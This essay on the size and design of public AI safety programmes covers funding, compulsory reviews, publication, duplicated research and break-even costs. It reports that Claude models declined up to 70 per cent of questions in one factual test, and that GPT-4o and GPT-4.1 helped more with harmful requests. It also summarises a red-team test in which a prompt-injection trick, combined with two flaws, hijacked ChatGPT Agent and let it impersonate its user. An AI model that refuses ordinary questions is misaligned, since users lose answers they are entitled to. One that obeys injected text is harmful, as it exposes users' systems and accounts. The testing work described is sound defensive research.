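A multi-year budget can make long projects easier to plan. AISI's spending plan runs to 2029/30, so it can start a three-year project without needing a new grant every spring, though a future chancellor could still revise the plan. A single upfront payment to a body with its own board would be safer because ministers couldn't easily take the money back, but it would also be harder for them to withdraw support from an institute that did poor work.

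### Compulsory reviews

Other members of Congress want to give the government more power over developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would make reviews compulsory.

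Under their bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, access to a covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to test whether the model could help with cyber-attacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work instead.

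The bill would solve the problem of developers refusing access, but it could make political control worse, because an administration in a dispute with one company could use a review to delay that company's model. The deadline limits the delay but doesn't stop the NSA from recommending changes that only a disfavoured company has to make. Developers should be able to appeal to a court or technical panel that can see the classified evidence, and Congress should receive the reasons for every recommendation.

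A government can also require companies to publish more themselves. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. If those disclosures went to the public as well as the government, officials couldn't suppress an unwelcome result by telling CAISSI not to publish it.

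### The duty to publish and the case for secrecy

The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office is legally required to publish its annual reports online. In August 2026, two senior Democrats on congressional defence committees complained that it had removed all of them from its public website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them, even those that had been public for years. The office had lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts.

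A Defense Department official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. This argument is serious because an AI system could combine hundreds of seemingly harmless reports to show which ships or missiles are easiest to defeat, so officials can't judge the danger by reading one report at a time. It is a less convincing reason to remove old reports, which an adversary could have copied long ago.

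A safety institute has similar reasons to keep some findings private. The exact words that get a model to write malicious software would help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. A score showing that the model can break into a simulated company network helps attackers much less, and it could persuade a hospital to update its software sooner. Institutes should publish such scores by a fixed date and withhold the working methods.

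Publishing assessments of only Chinese models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can fix a closed American model before a report comes out, but can't fix copies of an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded. Officials could reply that criminals can test open-weight models themselves, so they would learn little from the report. That is a fair point about overall scores, but it also applies to American models once customers can use them, which is a reason to publish their overall scores too.

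Who applies a security exception matters more than how it is worded. A minister or agency head could call almost any embarrassing result sensitive. A congressional committee with security clearance, or an independent commissioner in Britain, could read the full report and rule on disputed passages within a few weeks. The institute would publish the rest with a list of the subjects it had left out. The Pentagon case suggests that the law should also let someone outside the government go to court if the report isn't published.

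### Money from several countries

An institute funded by several governments could survive if one of them lost interest or took offence. The Alignment Project has several government backers but depends on AISI's staff. A stronger version would have its own employees and a board that no country controlled. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropies could pay for their monitoring network at first, but long-term government funding would make it less dependent on money made in AI.

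Joint testing also offers some protection against suppression. Two governments could agree in advance that either may publish a shared result, after removing security-sensitive details, unless the other objects to a specific passage within 30 days. Britain and America still published the Kimi K3 assessment together after the June halt, but this was an easy case because neither government had reason to protect a Chinese company.

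Shared funding would not guarantee an international institute access to models. Most of the leading developers are American, and the White House has reportedly asked two of them to withhold models from British testers. It could make the same request about an international institute, whose members might disagree about how hard to push back. The institute's most secure work would be on released and open-weight models, or on alignment theory, where no government has to approve access first.

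## When two programmes do the same work

A developer, AISI and the US centre can all spend the same fortnight testing one model for the same faults. Critics of public programmes call this duplication. The word covers several situations, and the only plainly wasteful one is when a team repeats work because it doesn't know somebody else has already done it. A team may also repeat a test on purpose to check the result, or two teams may try different approaches to one problem because nobody knows which will work.

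### Repeating work by accident

A researcher might spend six months on a defence against jailbreaks that another company tried and abandoned last year. The field would learn almost nothing, and the researcher could have spent the time on something else. This probably happens often, because developers rarely publish their failures and AISI keeps the details of its methods secret. The same lack of disclosure means nobody can say how often.

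Adding a public programme makes accidental duplication more likely, since there are more teams that don't talk to each other. But closing it wouldn't solve the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still repeat each other's failures. A confidential register of abandoned experiments would help more, and AISI could run one, since developers already trust it with unreleased models. It would need to record only the method, the model's rough size and the reason for stopping.

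### Checking an answer on purpose

The value of a deliberate check depends on whether the second tester has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose 20 in every 100 models have a serious fault, and the developer's test misses the fault in 30 per cent of those models but passes every sound one. Then 80 sound models and 6 faulty ones pass, so a model that passes still has a 7 per cent chance of being faulty (6 out of 86).

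If an outsider then runs a different test that is just as good and whose errors are independent of the developer's test, on average only 1.8 of those 6 faulty models pass, and the chance that a model is faulty after passing both tests falls to about 2 per cent. If the outsider repeats the developer's test, the same 6 models pass and the chance stays at 7 per cent.

An exact repeat still protects against a developer's arithmetical mistakes or misreported results. The Health Effects Institute reanalysed the air pollution data largely for this reason. AI tests need this check because their results can be fragile. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that scientists from companies, governments and universities drew up together, points out that simple design choices can cause different tests of an AI system's values to give very different results.

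### Several attempts at one problem

When nobody knows how to solve a problem, extra attempts raise the chance that somebody will. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.2, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.20 for one attempt, 0.36 for two and 0.488 for three. Each new attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. At £1 million per attempt, a second is worth paying for if a solution is worth more than £6.25 million (£1 million divided by the extra 0.16), and a third if it is worth more than about £7.8 million.

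This assumes that the attempts are independent. If they rely on the same idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.20 however many teams try. Most real cases lie between the two. If there is a 50% chance that two attempts rely on the same idea, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.28, halfway between 0.20 and 0.36.

An independent second attempt using a completely different method would also bring the total chance of success to 0.28, even with only a 10 per cent chance of working, because 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28. A public funder should therefore be willing to back an approach that looks half as promising as the companies' own, provided it is likely to fail for different reasons.

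By this measure, a public programme adds most where its methods differ from the companies'. Funding economists and mathematicians, as the Alignment Project does, is a better use of public money than funding another team to adjust the training methods Anthropic uses. The same applies to hiring. An AISI tester who came from OpenAI knows where faults usually are, but may miss the ones OpenAI misses. A colleague from GCHQ is less likely to miss the same faults.

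The agents in Anthropic's study of automated research were all copies of one Claude model. Running more copies is cheap, but if Claude tends to misunderstand a type of problem, a hundred copies may misunderstand it too.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson studied this question for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, the best design is very unclear, and a prototype is cheap compared with the finished system.

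He published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which will need another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good one if the tests reveal any.

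With one prototype, the average total cost is $90 million. A second adds $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, and the average total falls to $88 million. The Air Force therefore saves both money and time by paying for two designs, even though it discards one. The figures below for three prototypes use the same assumptions, and the last column counts each month of delay as a cost of $1 million.

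| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | $148m |
| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Nelson found that building three prototypes at once was best, and warned that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Scherer added the last row, objecting that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype, testing it and starting another only if it disappoints. That plan is the cheapest but the slowest. On these figures, it beats building two or three at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

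Delay is probably harmful in AI safety. Models are improving so fast that a safeguard finished two years late may have to work on a very different model from the one it was designed for. This is a reason to fund several lines of research in parallel rather than wait for one to fail before funding the next.

American officials applied the same reasoning to the wartime atomic bomb project. According to Scherer, they initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites, but it proved too difficult and they cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If they had funded only their favourite method, they could easily have chosen the centrifuge.

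The comparison with fighters is imperfect, though, because Nelson's Air Force can tell a good prototype from a bad one, whereas an alignment method may work on every model that exists and fail on a more capable one. If the Air Force learned nothing from testing prototypes, it would have to pick a design at random. Three prototypes would then cost $110 million on average, $20 million more than one, and save no time. Funding many approaches to alignment is therefore worthwhile only if someone also funds ways of telling which of them work.

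On the other hand, a safety programme can use more than one successful method. The Air Force needs only one fighter, but a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the ones that get through and monitor what the model does afterwards. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when additional successes are also valuable.

Competition can also produce too many attempts at the same problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple model to argue that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate far more than that. A firm racing for a patent counts the patent's full value as its gain, although much of that value would otherwise have gone to a rival. Excessive duplication could easily happen in the race to build better models, but it is less likely in research on harms to the public, where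 firms have little to gain by finishing first.

### Whether public money raises pay instead of research

More attempts need more researchers. If there aren't any to hire, a new programme can only take them from an old one.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American research as a whole. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay can't quickly increase the number of physicists. Goolsbee used the Current Population Survey, a regular government household survey, to compare scientists' pay with federal research spending. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that standard estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

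Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same pay rises. The column also claims that most of the money went into higher salaries, whereas Goolsbee's own summary claims only that "a significant fraction" did.

Higher pay also affects employers who get no public money. Suppose companies spend £100 million on researchers' salaries, the government adds £10 million, and this raises pay by 4 per cent. The £110 million buys only about 6 per cent more research. The companies' £100 million now buys nearly 4 per cent less, so the public programme has crowded out some of their work even though they haven't cut their budgets. If the number of researchers were fixed, pay would rise by 10 per cent and there would be no extra research.

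Later evidence on defence research points the other way. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied 26 industries across the OECD's mostly rich member countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. Simply comparing public funding with private research would be misleading, because governments may give money to industries that are already growing or to ones that are struggling. The study instead used changes in national defence research budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. It predicted the change in each industry's public funding from the change in the national budget and the industry's usual share of it, which is large for aerospace and tiny for textiles. It then measured how private research responded to the predicted change.

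In the industry data, 10 per cent more public research money led companies to spend about 5 per cent more of their own. At the average levels in the data, that means $6 of extra private research for each extra public dollar. But the average includes many industries where the government spends very little, which makes each public dollar look very productive. In American aerospace, where the government spends a lot, the same percentage increase means about 64 cents of extra private research for each extra dollar of public defence research.

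The estimate for individual French firms is much smaller, with 10 per cent more public money leading to about 1.2 per cent more private spending, or 85 cents for each euro. The plausible range is wide, from just below zero to more than twice that amount. Both sets of data count against heavy crowding out, but they don't justify a confident claim about how much private money each pound of public money will bring in.

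Moretti and colleagues also found, in the simpler version of their analysis, that the number of research staff rose by much more than their salaries, which suggests that industries could recruit from elsewhere. When they repeated the analysis using only the changes caused by defence budgets, most of the estimates were too imprecise to show whether this held. The finding does not necessarily conflict with Goolsbee's, because a single industry can hire engineers from other industries or from abroad, while a country that increases research everywhere soon runs out of people.

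### Why AI safety is different from aerospace

Moretti and colleagues give several reasons why public money might draw in private money. It can pay for an expensive laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, produce knowledge that makes further research worthwhile, or help firms that cannot borrow.

Leading AI developers can raise billions, so the last reason applies only to start-ups and non-profits. The other reasons fit the leading developers better. A public test suite saves every company the cost of building its own, which might lead companies to do more testing. AISI can also prompt private spending without giving grants. When it reports a way past a developer's safeguards, the developer has to pay engineers to fix the weakness.

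Part of the defence result probably doesn't carry over to AI safety. A company may do extra research on aircraft because it expects the air force to buy them. Moretti and colleagues tested for this effect in several ways and found that military spending on things other than research didn't predict private research, but they couldn't rule the effect out completely. Governments don't buy alignment research in the way they buy aircraft, so a safety programme can't count on companies doing extra research in the hope of sales.

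Developers may also leave some testing to AISI because AISI does it free. Outsiders couldn't measure this without audited figures for safety spending. AISI could guard against it by asking for the developer's results before starting its own tests. It would then notice if a company had cut back on testing, because the company would have fewer results to hand over.

### How many people there are to hire

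In 2025 perhaps 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. This is a rough count based on sources such as staff pages, and it probably leaves out many engineers who do some safety work alongside other jobs. The wider AI workforce is clearly far larger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026, though the number of postings is not the number of people employed.

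Companies can therefore expand safety research quickly by moving people they already employ. Anthropic is transferring 100 or more staff to safety projects, equal to about a sixth of that 2025 count. A government has no such reserve of AI engineers to reassign.

The field also has plenty of newcomers, but too few people who can supervise them. Fellowships in technical safety research could produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, several times the number of people who worked in the field full-time a year earlier. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders at organisations including developers, non-profits and government bodies. They said each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations with money to spend therefore hire very selectively, looking for people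 who can work alone from the start.

MATS describes this account as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and because MATS trains researchers, it has an interest in how others see the shortage. The account still fits what happened to the Alignment Project, which had applicants and backers but lost the people who ran it.

AI could worsen the shortage before easing it. The people MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, as AI agents take over more coding. Experienced engineers get more out of those agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it. But if organisations stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer experienced people to hire later.

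Goolsbee's warning therefore applies much more to senior safety researchers than to the field as a whole. A grant programme that offered them higher salaries would mostly move them between employers. The British government is unlikely to drive up OpenAI's salaries, though, because AISI pays less than the private sector. Most of the pressure on salaries comes from companies and well-funded non-profits, which hire away the people that public programmes need. When a developer raises its salaries, AISI has to pay more or lose staff, and it can do less research with the same budget.

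Some jobs don't overlap between the two programmes. According to MATS, developers separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products, and they fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers. Those jobs require detailed knowledge of the company's software, which nobody can learn outside the company. AISI competes with developers mainly for researchers and testers.

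Drawing on work on scientists' pay, Dugoua (2025) suggests in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that if more money for research only raises wages, the most direct policy may be to train more people. In AI safety, that would mean funding supervision as well as fellowships. A government could pay universities to release experienced computer scientists from teaching while they move into alignment, or pay established safety researchers for the time they spend supervising other people's students. It could also fund people from neighbouring fields, as the Alignment Project did, because funding an economist who stays at Yale does not draw staff away from Anthropic.

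### Agreeing on what to study

The *Singapore Consensus* was an attempt to agree on priorities across companies and countries. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes, and from leading Chinese universities. They took part as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything.

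A planning committee had written a draft by combining earlier lists, including those from AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participants commented on it in several rounds. Song and colleagues sort the resulting topics into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what people intend, and controlling systems after release. The topics cover technical research, not policy.

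The most useful idea for avoiding waste is what Song and colleagues call areas of mutual interest, meaning research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. Their examples include methods of evaluating risks and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. They also prioritise secure infrastructure that would let outsiders evaluate a model thoroughly without being able to steal it, which would remove one of developers' main reasons for limiting access.

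A list of priorities doesn't decide who works on what, so everyone who agrees that a topic matters may start on it with similar methods. Extra attempts add least when the methods are similar. The list would be more useful if funders published what each was already paying for under every heading. A government could then look for headings with little work, or with plenty of work that all relied on the same idea.

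### Testing together

The safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, and several of them have since run the same tests on the same models. These joint exercises are partly a check on the testers. If two institutes get different results, they may have set up the test differently, and it is better to find this out before a government acts on the result. One exercise in 2025 covered ten languages. No institute had the speakers to test them all alone, but together they could divide the work.

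Shared software such as Inspect makes these comparisons easier, but a fault in the software, or in a popular set of questions, could mislead everyone who uses it. Institutes should therefore share the software that runs the tests but each keep writing some of their own tasks. Keeping some tasks private also stops developers from training their models on them.

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy,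 while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but got more answers wrong.

Each company learned something its own tests hadn't made obvious. A developer that compares a model only with its predecessors may not notice a habit they all share, and a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But both companies had already released these models, so the exercise couldn't stop a dangerous one from reaching customers. The companies also train their models in similar ways and hire from the same small group of people, so they may well miss the same things. No one outside the two companies could make them repeat the exercise.

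### One useful repeat and one that added little

In 2025 the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, after OpenAI had already tested it. The centre's staff found two security flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections prevented their use. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads while working. The combined attack could take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day of the centre's report.

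That test changed the conclusion about the product because the centre took a different approach, combining conventional hacking with an attack on the model itself. A team that specialised in either one might have stopped when the flaws looked useless.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 confirmed what Anthropic had already concluded about the model's hacking ability, so the company had no reason to change its decision to withhold the model. An independent check was still useful because ministers could cite it, but a third or fourth test of the same ability would have added almost nothing. The testers' time would have been better spent checking whether Mythos would attack a system without being told to.

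## How large a public programme should be

Nobody can say how much a given amount of spending on safety research will reduce the danger from AI. A government can still do a break-even analysis, working out how much the research would have to reduce the danger to justify its cost and then judging whether a reduction that large is plausible.

### The break-even test

Suppose a programme costs C and the government fears a loss worth L. The programme pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least:

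C ÷ L

To break even, a $10 billion programme has to lower the probability of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point, for example from 5 to 4 per cent. The last column below shows how much of a 5 per cent risk each programme would have to remove.

| Cost | Loss | Fall needed | Share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $100bn | 10 points | Impossible |
| $10bn | $1tn | 1 point | One-fifth |
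| $10bn | $10tn | 0.1 points | One-fiftieth |
| $1bn | $1tn | 0.1 points | One-fiftieth |
| $100m | $1tn | 0.01 points | 1 part in 500 |
| $10m | $1tn | 0.001 points | 1 part in 5,000 |

The $10 million in the bottom row is CAISSI's yearly budget, and the $100 million above it is roughly what Jay Obernolte thinks the centre will need.

If the feared loss is large enough, almost any programme passes the test, even one that lowers the risk by only 0.001 points. This is a weakness, because nobody could measure a fall that small, so a useless programme could pass too.

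A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test and still be too big. Suppose the first $1 billion lowers the risk of a $1 trillion loss by 0.5 percentage points, and the next $9 billion lowers it by only 0.6 points more. The whole programme costs $10 billion and reduces expected losses by $11 billion. But the last $9 billion reduces them by only $6 billion, so the government should have stopped at $1 billion.

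Accidents short of a catastrophe can also cause losses. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) examines how the costs of "normal AI accidents" could reduce what a country gains from AI. The Federation of American Scientists argues that unreliable systems also hold back beneficial uses. Research that makes AI more reliable would therefore have value even if there were no threat of disaster. If $10 billion of research produced $4 billion of these benefits, it would need to lower the risk of the $1 trillion loss by only 0.6 percentage points to break even.

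### RAND's break-even study

The American research organisation RAND applied this method in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' Dutch-language discussion page *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

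Testing many assumptions makes sense because estimates of the risk differ so widely that a result based on one of them would persuade only people who already accepted that estimate. Counting AI's benefits matters too, because safety work that delays a useful system also delays its benefits, and the programme's budget doesn't include that loss.

RAND pays for some of its work on advanced AI with philanthropic gifts. It says on the page for its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that these gifts and its own operating income fund the centre, and that donors have no influence over findings.

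### Spending 16 per cent of GDP

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, reaches a much larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

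Jones then derives a rule for the share of GDP, s, that a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

He suggests cautious values of 1 per cent for the risk, 180 years of consumption for the value of a person's remaining life, and 0.01 for the effectiveness of spending, meaning that 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The product of the three is 1.8 per cent of a year's consumption.

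In the baseline of Jones's full model, the 1 per cent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year until the danger arrives, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best policy in the model is to spend nothing.

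Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year fails a break-even test on Jones's own numbers, at least in the March 2025 version. He values eliminating the half of the risk that spending can remove at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Ten years of this spending would cost 158 per cent of a year's GDP, over two and a half times the maximum benefit. The model appears to include only one year's cost, although the benefit takes ten years of spending to achieve. If it included all ten years, the best amount to spend at the baseline would be zero.

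Large spending makes sense again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, with the cost corrected and everything else unchanged, the best policy is to spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The best level of spending therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggests at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, but he wrote the paper before that.

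*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to go well but people permanently give up part of their yearly consumption. Even at a 1 per cent risk of doom, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption. The paper calls current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the 10 per cent figure assumes the risk is removed entirely, which no research programme can guarantee.

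Neither figure is a research budget. The Covid cost in Jones's comparison was mostly lost business, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be slowing its development. $310 billion a year would give each of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 more than $500 million, so most of the money would have to go to something else, such as protecting power grids and hospitals.

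### Whether more research means less danger

The fall in risk is the hardest number to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Economists who need a number have to rely on someone's judgement. Gan bases his estimate on the view that a 12-month pause in AI development, with safety research continuing, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If that view is wrong, his estimate of what extra research would achieve is wrong too.

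How quickly returns fall is also an assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ original share)

Four times the original share of computing power makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and 16 times the share makes it 2.5 times as fast. The second increase adds four times as much computing power as the first but only twice as much speed, so each added unit achieves half as much.

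Returns may fall more slowly for a new public programme, because it can start with subjects that hardly anyone has studied. They could fall faster for grants if the best researchers already have enough money. A funder could learn how fast returns are falling by comparing the last projects it paid for with the first.

Better AI could also change the returns on safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that Dario Amodei believes current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they once could. Results from Anthropic's automated researchers support this view, but only for faults that already have benchmarks.

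### Results that come too late

If there is an even chance that a programme's results will arrive too late, a programme that would otherwise lower the risk by one percentage point lowers it by only half a point on average. To break even, it would have to be twice as effective as one whose results were certain to arrive in time.

The risk of catastrophe also accumulates while people wait. If it is 1 per cent a month, it reaches about 11 per cent over a year, and research that takes a year to finish can't reduce the risk during that year. In Gan's model, doing more of the safety work at the start, rather than keeping its share constant throughout, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.53 to 8.54 percentage points, depending on the assumptions.

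Grant programmes are slow compared with AI progress. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its awards in February 2026. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete roughly doubled in that time. A government that wants results within a year may do better to expand an existing team, or to pay for research that doesn't depend on the details of today's models.

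### What else the money could buy

Breaking even is too low a standard if the same money could do more elsewhere. If a government could spend $10 billion on hospitals and gain $30 billion in better health, a safety programme of the same size would have to produce benefits worth $30 billion too. For a programme meant to prevent a $1 trillion loss, that means lowering the probability of the loss by three percentage points, rather than the one point needed to break even.

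AI safety research often competes most closely for money with other ways of limiting the harm from AI. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government's plans included both more money for AISI and AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Fixing a hospital's software helps whether or not anyone solves alignment, and officials can count the repairs. But those repairs would do much less against an AI system looking for flaws nobody had found yet, so a sensible budget pays for both repairs and safety research.

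### How much the field can absorb

AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13. The number of rejections may overstate how much worthwhile research went unfunded. A first application needed only about 1,200 words, so a team could easily submit a weak idea. Some rejected teams may also have found money elsewhere, and some proposals may have duplicated others.

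The 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't get a grant are better evidence, because specialists had judged them on all five criteria and helped to improve them. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding all 41 would have cost around £18 million. The reviewers may still have been right to reject them. AISI hasn't published their scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the weakest of the 41 was nearly as good as the funded projects or had a serious flaw.

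OpenAI's £5.6 million gift, enough for about 12 average grants, paid for good proposals that AISI had already vetted. A smaller fund would therefore have left sound projects without money. The gift doesn't show whether there were enough good proposals to use another £50 million.

Policy fellowships attract even more interest. Over 3,700 people applied to one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But an applicant with a good idea for a law may have no use for a grant in alignment theory.

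The supply of qualified staff sets a firmer limit. Suppose a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, including salary, computing power and an office. A $10 billion programme spread over five years could pay for about 6,700 of them, 11 times the 2025 count. A government couldn't find that many at once, let alone enough senior people to supervise them. It could spend the money faster on computing power, but it would still need researchers with good uses for it.

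### Comparing public budgets with the industry's

People who want bigger public programmes often point to how much companies spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about $50 million went on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went on making AI more capable. The gap is still wide. Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion. CAISSI's $10 million is less than 0.1 per cent of that, and AISI's core budget is less than 1 per cent.

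These ratios show how small the public bodies are, but not how large they should be. Anthropic's expenses include answering millions of customers' questions, and AISI doesn't need more testers each time the company gains a customer. If Anthropic halved its spending, the public share would double without anyone doing more safety research. A government should list the work it wants done, such as testing every leading model before release, and estimate what that would cost.

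The industry's spending raises the cost of a public programme, because it drives up researchers' pay and the amount of computing power that testers need. A public budget that stays flat while the industry grows will therefore buy less each year.

### Those who want much more, and those who don't

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that AI assurance, the work of checking that systems are safe, is a market failure and that philanthropy is too small to fix it. It cites the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, whose funding it says increased patents without crowding out private investment. This is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because drug companies can sell what they develop from public research, while much alignment research has no buyer.

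The New Lines Institute (2026) wants $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logical rules, because it considers machine learning too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. This would be $300 million a year, 30 times CAISSI's budget. The full sum would break even if it lowered the probability of a $1 trillion loss by only 0.15 percentage points. Some of this work is worth funding because it differs from the developers' main methods, but $1.5 billion is a lot to spend on one approach before anyone knows whether it works on frontier models.

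Someone can believe the danger is serious and still want public programmes kept small. Developers have the models, the engineers and the money, and Anthropic can move 100 people to safety work faster than a ministry can run a grant competition. Extra public money might pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Terence Kealey argues that science does better without government support, which would be another reason to keep programmes small. The US government has largely left the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press.

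Competition weakens the case for leaving the work to companies. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. In the model, each firm gives a smaller share of its resources to safety as the number of competitors grows. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the result to be harmful, because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. The result is theoretical, and it supports rules on the pace of development at least as much as it supports research grants.

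Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think governments should prepare for AI that automates its own development, but with measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the severe risks prove unlikely. A $10 billion alignment programme would not meet that standard, but expert staff and shared testing software would, because governments also need them to deal with ordinary accidents.

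A government could expand its grant funding in steps. It could run a second Alignment Project round of the same size, publish the reviewers' scores for the proposals just above and below the funding cutoff, and double the next round if the two groups' scores were similar.
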